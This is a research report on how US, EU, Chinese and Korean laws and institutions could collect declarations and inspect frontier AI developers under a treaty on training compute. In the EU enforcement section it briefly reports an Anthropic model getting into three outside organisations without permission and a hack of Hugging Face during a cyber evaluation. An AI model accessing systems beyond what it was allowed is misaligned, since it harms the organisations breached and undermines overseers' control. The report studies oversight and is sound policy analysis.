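The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits, with civil penalties and injunctions for those that did not, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It defined large developers as those with revenue above $500 million, the Washington Examiner reported. The choice of threshold matters because a start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train a frontier model without meeting that definition.

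The MONITOR Act would require developers to seek approval before each release. This would cover any company that wanted to sell its model, but not one with no plans to release it. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the checking to private organisations, so the US government would answer to other treaty members for findings it had not made itself.

The SAFE AI Act deals with more of these problems than the others. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally, a stage AISI has no right to see. CAISI could also make developers specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one of the main inputs, so this could amount to a domestic version of a treaty's compute limit. There would be civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara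 Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

CAISI would have to grow a great deal to do this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a requirement to assess models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. The institute also thinks that, with only about five frontier labs, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress funds it.

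All four bills have little time left to pass. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which should help bills with Democratic sponsors. Trump would still have to sign them, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

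### What an implementing statute would have to add

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the regulations specifying what companies had to declare came out at the end of 1999. For more than two years, the government had treaty obligations that it could not make industry meet. An AI treaty would create the same gap unless Congress passed an implementing law at about the time of ratification.

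The most important part of that law would be a permanent duty to declare. The 2024 rule is a good starting point, because BIS has already worked out the timetable and the questions. Congress would have to replace the rule's thresholds with the treaty's and say that the purpose is to carry out the treaty, so that nobody would have to argue about national defence or consumer protection. The duty should depend on computing power rather than on revenue or whether a model is released. It would also have to bind the owners and operators of large data centres, since many of them rent their chips to other companies and train no frontier models themselves.

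The statute would then have to name an office to receive the declarations and give it the power to demand records and answers when a declaration looked wrong. BIS has experience with chemical declarations and CAISI has staff who understand models, so the two might share the work. Refusal would need a serious penalty. The $10,000 fine in the Defense Production Act would not deter a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, though the threat of prison for its executives might.

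The law would also have to let the government use the information it obtained to enforce the treaty, which the AI Security and Innovation Act would forbid, and share the necessary data with the international inspectorate. It would have to require companies to admit the inspectors and include a procedure for getting a warrant if a company refused.

The statute could omit the stronger bills' provisions for licensing models, writing safety standards and making developers liable for what their models do, because an office can collect and check declarations without them. It would burden companies less than the SAFE AI Act, but Congress might find it harder to pass because foreign inspectors would see some of the information companies declare.

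## What can the EU AI Office demand, and does it reach premises?

The EU AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model and examine the model, including its weights. The European Commission, to which the office belongs, can require the developer to withdraw the model from the European market and can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate. Neither AISI nor CAISI has comparable powers. But the AI Office has no right to enter a building to investigate a model, and it may have no power over models that never go on sale.

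The AI Office's powers come from the EU AI Act of 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to "providers", the act's term for companies that develop a model and put it on the market. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, every provider must document certain information about the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

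The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. This notification is the closest equivalent in British, American or EU law to a treaty declaration, because it can be due while the model is still in training.

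Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have longer to comply, until August 2027, according to the law firm note in WSGR Data Advisor.

### From a first request to a fine

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a model in the EU, and the AI Office wants to know how well the company tested the model's hacking abilities. It would start with a request under Article 91, possibly after a "structured dialogue" with the company. According to Springlex's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documents that the act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request has a deadline, which the company can ask to extend if it gives reasons.

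If the company sends its safety report but leaves out the test results, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can evaluate a model when the documents are insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists.

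Article 92 mentions access through interfaces and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company may not impose technical constraints that seriously hamper the evaluation, so it probably could not leave its cyber filters on. AISI can only ask companies not to impose such constraints. The Commission can also make the company disable logs that would show what the evaluators were doing.

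If the company refuses access, the Commission can open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and experts can see the Commission's file. The Commission can then impose a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 101*. For this company, that is €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the act's rules on models, withholding information, refusing access and ignoring a required measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, which would be €200 million here. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for these. The lower figures match Article 99(5), which covers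 misleading answers about AI systems, a separate category from models.

A start-up with hardly any revenue could still face a €15 million fine, because 3% of turnover exceeds that amount only above €500 million.

The Commission must base the fine on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to act, but each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

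After paying a fine, the company might still refuse to hand over the model. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules for setting the amount, but does not list a power to impose them. The Commission has stronger powers under Article 93, where it can require a company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A demand to reduce a systemic risk must be based on an evaluation, so a company might hope to block it by refusing access. The Commission can still demand that the company withdraw the model, because that does not require an evaluation.

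The company could also settle. If it offers to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make its commitments legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to how companies settle competition cases. If the company broke its commitments, the Commission could reopen proceedings.

In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. If it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The House of Commons business committee complained in November that no British body could do this.

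All of this depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe. Withdrawing a model from the European market does not delete its weights or stop its developer from using it in California.

### Who can enter a building

Articles 91 to 93 give the AI Office no power to enter premises. The nearest power is the access to hosting infrastructure that the implementing regulation allows. This could oblige a developer to let evaluators log in to its servers, but it does not entitle officials to enter the data centre and count the chips.

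The AI Office does have a power of entry for AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT is the model underneath it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, created this power and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

The amendment makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It does the same for systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions in the European Commission's text of *Article 75* include systems for running critical infrastructure, certain systems that police forces and banks provide, and products such as medical devices that have their own safety laws.

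For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether goods on sale are safe. Regulation 2019/1020 lets these authorities make unannounced inspections. The AI Office's inspectors can enter a company's business premises, examine and copy records and data, question staff, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared an earlier draft of these powers to those in competition law.

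If a company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. In countries where entry requires a court's permission, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot reconsider whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Refusing an inspection that the AI Office has formally ordered can cost a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal, or about €2.7 million a day for the company in the example.

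| | General-purpose models | AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 91 to 93 and 101 | 75 to 75d |
| Documents and answers | The provider must supply what the Commission requests | Compulsory only if the AI Office makes a formal decision |
| Technical access | Interfaces, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure | Access to the system and explanations of it |
| Power of entry | None | Business premises in the EU |
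| Maximum fine for refusal | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Daily penalties | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The power of entry would be less useful to a treaty authority than it looks, because it covers only premises in the EU and most leading developers train their models in the United States. Inspectors at an American company's European office might find useful documents and people to question, but probably not a training cluster. France's Mistral is the obvious exception.

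The inspection would also have to be part of an investigation into the system. For example, if the AI Office suspected that a chatbot was breaking the act's ban on manipulative AI, it could search the company's premises for evidence. If it used the same visit to check how much computation had gone into the underlying model, the company would have good grounds to object. The amendment restricts the use of information from these investigations to the purposes of the AI Act, so the AI Office could not put it into a treaty declaration.

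These gaps would be fairly easy to close on paper. The EU could extend the inspection power to models and allow the information to be used for the treaty. It would also have to cover the owners of large data centres, since the act regulates companies that provide AI and doesn't require a register of who owns the chips.

### Models that never go on sale

The AI Act applies to providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition of a general-purpose model, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a literal reading, the act does not cover a frontier model that its developer never releases.

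Other parts of the act support the opposite reading. The duty to notify the Commission can apply before training is complete. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the dangers of developing them, as well as of selling and using them. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the act, exempts a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts can use a recital as guidance, but it cannot create a duty on its own.

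The AI Office can therefore probably ask about the training of a model that a company plans to put on the European market. If a company keeps a model in-house and uses it to write the software it sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that the model is essential to the product. The argument is much weaker for a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only for research, the kind of internal use that AISI's directors warned Burnham about.

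The act also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows. The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow, since a model on general sale stays within the act even if an army also buys it. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes no such exception for military sites. If an AI treaty followed it, the AI Office could not supply the military part of the declarations.

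### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office prefers talking to companies over issuing orders. It has held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as "a first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

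The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September, the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). They went to more than 30 providers. Some questions concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary dialogues or had not published summaries of their training data.

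The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. A company that ignored its letter might still argue that the Commission's title led it to think a reply was optional.

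In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her remarks from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Euronews reported that the requests concerned OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model getting into three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

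Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act exempts the testing of models before release, and the Hugging Face hack began in a cyber evaluation, so the answer may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market. If the exemption applied, the AI Office could not compel the company to explain an incident during testing, even though such an incident may be a government's first sign of danger.

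The Commission does not appear to have ordered an evaluation, a withdrawal or a fine yet. But sending questions to more than 30 companies at once is already close to how a treaty authority collects declarations. The main difference is that the act sets no annual timetable for these requests, and each one must serve to check compliance with the act. The Commission also plans to distinguish between companies in a way that a treaty authority could not. Christoph reports that companies that have signed its voluntary code of practice can expect more trust and fewer requests than those that have not, such as Meta.

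### France, Ireland or the Commission?

If France and Ireland joined an AI treaty, each would have its own duties under the treaty. But Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce model providers' duties under the Act, so a French authority that needed a developer's test results would have to ask the Commission to obtain them.

The AI Office could be slow to respond when a national authority suspects a breach involving an AI system that the office supervises. It has up to four months to decide whether to act, whereas chemical inspectors can arrive at 48 hours' notice.

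The member states might not be free to join an AI treaty on their own. Under the EU's founding treaties, only the EU can conclude an international agreement that would affect its common rules, and an agreement on what model developers must report could well affect them. The EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in its own name in 2024. But national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so a treaty that covered civil and military AI would probably need both the EU and its members to join.

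Nuclear inspections already work in a similar way. An agreement between Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), its member states without nuclear weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency has been in force since 1977. Operators of civil nuclear plants send their accounts of nuclear material to the Commission, which has its own inspectors and reports to the agency.

On that pattern, the AI Office would collect declarations about civil models for the whole EU and pass them to the international inspectorate. National authorities would meet the inspectors, apply for warrants and call the police if a company refused entry. The AI Act already requires them to help with the AI Office's inspections. Each government would remain responsible for its defence laboratories, if the treaty covered them. The negotiators would also have to settle who is responsible for a missing declaration,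 because France, for example, could otherwise breach the treaty by failing to declare information that only the Commission had the power to demand.

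## What does China's filing system give the Cyberspace Administration?

The filing system gives the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) a file on each generative AI service that reaches the Chinese public and could influence opinion. CAC can test the model before launch, ask how the company trained it and suspend the service. It already does much of the routine work of a treaty authority. It uses fixed forms and deadlines, and has more than a thousand services on file. But a developer that keeps its model in-house does not have to file.

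The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and belongs to both the Communist Party and the state. It runs two filing systems under different rules, and a company often has to file under both for the same product.

### The algorithm registry

The older system, the algorithm registry, began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. CAC issued them together with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. They apply to software that ranks search results, picks the next video or assigns jobs to delivery drivers (Toner, Creemers and Webster, *Translation*, 2022). A provider has to file only if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Under rules from 2018, such services include forums, chat rooms, short video and live streaming.

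Suppose a company in Hangzhou launches a short-video app on 1 June. It then has ten working days to file its name, the type of algorithm, the algorithm's purpose, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The Cyberspace Administration (CAC) has 30 working days to reply. It must accept the filing if the papers are complete, so the app should have its filing number by late July. The company has to display the number in the app, report any change within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

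CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including ones for algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They applied the filing requirement to companies that supply the technology and also to those that run the service, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). If the Hangzhou company bought its face-swapping software from a supplier in Shenzhen, both might have to file.

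CAC announces the synthetic-media algorithms in batches. The June 2024 batch, the largest up to then, had 492 algorithms, and a later one that year had 487, according to Digital Watch's *487 new AI algorithms from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent approved in China*.

### Filing a generative AI service

The company now wants to add a chatbot that runs on its own model. This brings it under the Interim Measures for generative AI, which CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing if the service could influence public opinion (AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). In practice, CAC has based a separate procedure on this requirement. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*, because the company files its algorithm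 with the central CAC and its generative service with the provincial office.

The company starts by testing its own model or hiring someone to do it. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the detailed requirements in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded them in November 2025. The 2024 version set these minimum requirements:

- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
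- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 kinds of risk. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. These include questions about China's political system, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

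The company sends the Zhejiang provincial office the results, along with the company's test questions, list of blocked keywords and data-labelling rules. Officials then test the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC's local offices were putting batches of questions to models and reviewing the training data. An employee of one Hangzhou company told the newspaper that a CAC team had come to the company's office and worked from a conference room.

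The provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. The Interim Measures do not explicitly require a company to wait for this approval before launching, but companies generally wait. The algorithm rules let a company launch first and file afterwards.

| | Algorithm registry | Generative AI filing |
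|---|---|---|
| Rules | 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, 2023 rules on synthetic media | 2023 Interim Measures |
| Subject of the filing | An algorithm | A service and the model behind it |
| Timing | Within ten working days after launch | Before launch, in practice |
| Office | Central CAC | Provincial office, then central CAC |
| Testing | The company assesses itself | The company tests the model, then officials do |
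| What the public sees | A short description and a filing number | Name, provider, province, filing number and date |

On 9 November 2026, CAC opened a single website for both kinds of filing and closed the old algorithm system, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The two kinds of filing remain separate legal duties.

A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's filed model has less to do. It registers with the local office and must show users which model it relies on. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and 955 applications the local registration, according to CAC's latest announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

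Full filings grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). They reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Foreign companies also file. Apple Intelligence was one of seven on-phone services whose completed filings CAC announced on 15 July 2026, according to *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (Zhang, 2026).

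Few of the 1,245 services can involve a frontier model, and the published list doesn't show which ones do. A treaty authority would want a much shorter list that includes the size of each training run.

### Questions, visits and seizures

CAC can ask for more information after a company has filed. Article 28 of the algorithm rules requires providers to keep network records, cooperate with inspections and give officials technical and data support. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a provider under inspection must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. (AGORA's English version has "models" where the Chinese text has the word for "scale".) Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

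The scale of the training data would be very useful to a treaty authority because it helps in estimating how much computation was used to train a model. A common way is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses at a time, then by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty. CAC can already demand the number of tokens and could probably get the number of parameters as part of the explanation of the algorithm, but it would have to trust the company's figures for both.

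Neither set of rules gives CAC a power to enter premises or seize equipment. The rules could not have created a power of seizure, because under China's Administrative Coercion Law ministries cannot do that in rules of their own. CAC has to rely on other legislation:

- **The 2018 rules on security assessments.** CAC and the police may visit a company, normally together, if they think its written assessment makes a visit necessary.
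- **The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.** When CAC investigates a suspected misuse of personal data, its officials can inspect premises and copy records. With the approval of the agency's head, they can also seal or seize equipment.

Training data nearly always contains some personal information, so the CAC could often find grounds to inspect a developer's servers. But it would have to suspect misuse of personal data, and a training run above a treaty limit would not count as misuse. The EU AI Office's power of entry is restricted in a similar way.

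The police have broader powers. The Ministry of Public Security's 2018 rules on internet inspections let two or more officers enter the offices and machine rooms of internet companies, including those that run data centres. The officers can question managers, copy records and check that security measures work. The 2021 Data Security Law requires companies to hand over data that the police or the state security service need for national security or a criminal investigation. This law applies to anyone who handles data in mainland China, so a developer could not refuse on the grounds that its model was unreleased.

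### Fines and suspensions

The fines are small for an AI company. Failing to file an algorithm, or filing false information to get a filing number, can cost 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). Refusing a data request from the police or state security under the Data Security Law can cost up to 500,000 yuan.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for a company to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The maximum for an individual is 1 million yuan. Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed* explains that the highest fines are for companies whose security failures have serious consequences. The maximum under the EU AI Act can be hundreds of times higher for a large developer.

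The amendment also added an article on AI and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening its monitoring of AI risks, but it creates no duty for developers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* that the amendment did not change network operators' obligations.

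CAC's main sanction is to stop a service. The Interim Measures allow it to order a suspension if a provider refuses to correct a violation, and Digital Watch reports that Chinese app stores can remove companies that fail to register synthetic-media algorithms. CAC also runs enforcement campaigns, and the first phase of one in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A suspension would cost a company that depends on its app far more than CAC's fines, but it would not threaten a laboratory that has no public service.

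### What companies do not have to file

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption leaves out several kinds of model that a treaty would probably cover.

The Interim Measures would not apply if the Hangzhou company trained a much stronger model and gave it only to its own engineers. They also would not apply to a university's research model, a model the company sold only to customers in Brazil, or a model the army built for itself.

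It is unclear whether the filing requirement covers models with downloadable weights, because the Interim Measures regulate services and publishing weights may not count as one. By July 2026 people around the world had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, an industry ministry official said in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Most well-known developers also run a chatbot in China, so they have to file anyway, but a developer that only publishes weights could argue that it does not have to.

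Research is still subject to some regulation. Under ethics rules that the science ministry and other bodies issued in 2023, institutions must have a committee review sensitive research. Outside experts must then check the review if the research involves models that can mobilise the public or shape opinion, or highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. But the institution's own committee does the first review, and the rules set no threshold for the amount of computation.

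The filing rules also don't cover computing sites. A company that owns 50,000 AI chips and rents them to others does not offer a generative AI service, so it has nothing to file. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* update for the last two months of 2025, TC260 was planning guidelines on AI chips and on servers that come with a model installed. These guidelines are meant to make the hardware more secure, and the government would not learn from them who owns it.

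The Interim Measures are better suited to products. Newer rules have extended the filing system toward products, including measures on human-like AI companions, effective July 2026. CAC's September and October filings included one AI companion service and three services that run on phones.

### A declaration system or a censorship tool?

The filing system could serve as a model for treaty declarations because it already works on a large scale. Companies have to file even when nobody suspects them of anything, and they have to keep the information up to date. Local offices do the first checks before the central body approves the filing. Neither Britain nor the United States has anything comparable for AI, and the EU's nearest equivalent is a one-off notification.

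The opposing view is that CAC built the system to control what people can read. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that the government increasingly builds political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. The list of 31 risks supports this. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest are mainly about business misconduct, personal rights and accuracy. None covers whether a model can break into a computer network or act against its developer's wishes.

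TC260 has acknowledged those dangers. In its 2024 document, it told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. But it set no tests or thresholds for these dangers, so a company could meet the numerical requirements without measuring any of them. TC260's voluntary governance framework of September 2025 also discusses the loss of human control over AI.

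CAC could fairly easily replace the questions with ones about training computation and the results of hacking tests, using the same form and offices. Changing who has to file would be harder, because limiting filing to models the public can use makes sense for a censor. Models that the public cannot use have no effect on public opinion, so CAC has had little reason to ask about them, but a treaty authority would have to start with those models.

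A state could model its collection of declarations on the filing system, but the system is of little help in deciding which companies should make them. Although CAC's experience would save China some years of administrative work, it would not give the international inspectorate a list of frontier training runs.

### The other Chinese candidates

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology knows more about computing sites than the Cyberspace Administration does. It oversees the licences that companies need to rent out data-centre space. But these licences are for companies that sell services to others, so a developer could build a data centre for its own use without one. The ministry also helped write the algorithm rules and the Interim Measures, and it hosts China's chemical weapons authority. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology,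 tests AI models.

Police registration covers some of those private sites. Under a long-standing scheme that grades computer systems by importance, operators must register all but the lowest grade with the local police, whether or not outsiders use them. A large training cluster should be on that register. Its entry would describe how important the system is and how the owner protects it, but the police would have to start asking about chips and computation. Because the police have the right to enter machine rooms, they would be the Chinese body best able to get inspectors into a site. Foreign governments and companies might be uncomfortable working with them on anything else.

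The China AI Safety and Development Association is the nearest Chinese counterpart to AISI. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, and brings together existing institutions such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's academy. The network represents China in discussions with foreign institutes but has no power to demand anything from companies. Its members could run tests under an arrangement like the conditional treaty, but a government body would have to get them access to the models.

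The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, has more influence over policy than over individual companies. In July 2026 it published an action plan for international AI cooperation that includes work on safety, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering centre. Governments signed an agreement that month to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

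A later issue of the digest reported that the commission had promised at the end of July to speed up work on a national AI law, and that the national standards body had begun work on a compulsory security standard for AI agents. The standard will cover agent applications, so it is unlikely to help much with training runs.

The AI law could do more, because a statute can create powers of entry and seizure that ministries' own rules cannot. To serve a treaty, the law would have to require a declaration before training starts, based on the amount of computation and regardless of who will use the model, and require data-centre owners to report their chips. CAC could then collect the declarations through its new website, while the industry ministry checked the computing figures and the police helped inspectors enter sites. If the law only turned the existing filing rules into a statute, CAC would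 gain heavier penalties, but only against the services offered to the public that it already regulates.

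## Could the Japanese, Korean, Singaporean, Canadian or Indian institutes serve?

None of the five institutes could serve as a national authority on its own, because none can compel companies to answer questions. They are research bodies, and any legal power their countries have over AI companies belongs to ministries and regulators. Korea has gone furthest, giving its science ministry the right to inspect AI companies from January 2026, but the fines are very low and the ministry has promised to use its powers sparingly at first.

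### Korea's law on very large models

Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. Article 32 of the act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers AI systems trained with a very large amount of computation. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. They must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

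A Korean decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Park (2026), a law professor who sits on the presidential AI council, explains in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that a system above the threshold counts only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and its risks could have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A company could therefore argue that its system is above the threshold but not dangerous enough to count.

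So far the ministry does not seem to have applied Article 32 to anyone. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, figures that Park cites but calls speculative. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have probably used more. Yet in June 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026) reported that no model had to comply yet. It also described global developers' cooperation as essential for checking how much computation a model used. A foreign company can therefore probably avoid Article 32, at least for a while, by not disclosing that figure.

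Suppose the ministry suspects an American developer of doing this. The act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Large foreign companies, such as those that averaged a million Korean users in the last quarter of the previous year, must appoint a representative in Korea. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, Article 40 lets the ministry demand data from a company it suspects of breaking the act's main rules and inspect its premises and business records. Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, much more than chemical inspectors have to give.

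If the inspectors found a breach, the ministry could order the company to correct it or suspend the offending activity. A company that ignored the order would face a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU could fine a company more than 30,000 times as much if its turnover were €20 billion.

A company might not be fined for refusing an inspection. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for a fine: ignoring an order, failing to tell users about AI, and failing to appoint a representative. Refusing an inspection is not among them, so the ministry might have to issue an order first and then fine the company for disobeying it.

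For now, the ministry is unlikely to get that far. According to the US International Trade Administration, it has postponed most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. An unreported large training run would probably not qualify as serious harm.

Models that a company never releases are another gap. Park explains that the act defines a developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI. A company that trains a model in Seoul only for its own engineers arguably falls outside that definition. Even for released models, Article 32 requires a report on how the developer manages risk, but not advance notice of training or a list of chips.

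### The institute inside ETRI

The Korean AI Safety Institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. It opened in November 2024, before the AI Basic Act became law. Article 12 of the act now gives it a statutory basis, which neither AISI nor CAISI has, but its task is to research and analyse safety risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the science minister is responsible for both enforcing the act and running the institute.

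The Korean institute already does some of a treaty authority's technical work. It drafted the guideline for developers on complying with Article 32. It also tests Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in hacking and national security, and for what AI agents might do on their own (정, 2026).

The Korean institute depends on agreements for help from foreign developers. OpenAI signed one in June 2026, its fourth with a national institute after those with the US, the UK and Japan. They agreed to share test methods and benchmarks and to exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society. These terms do not oblige OpenAI to tell the institute how much computation went into a model.

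*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that dislikes the act's computing threshold, proposes amending Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate systems already in use. The amendment would make the institute more useful to the ministry but would still not cover models in training.

A better fix for a treaty might be to send the institute's experts along on the ministry's inspections. The act's table of contents, from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), lists provisions on delegating authority and entrusting tasks (Article 39) and on treating certain people as public officials when the penalty rules apply (Article 41). If those provisions cover inspections, Korea could combine the ministry's right of entry with the institute's expertise by decree.

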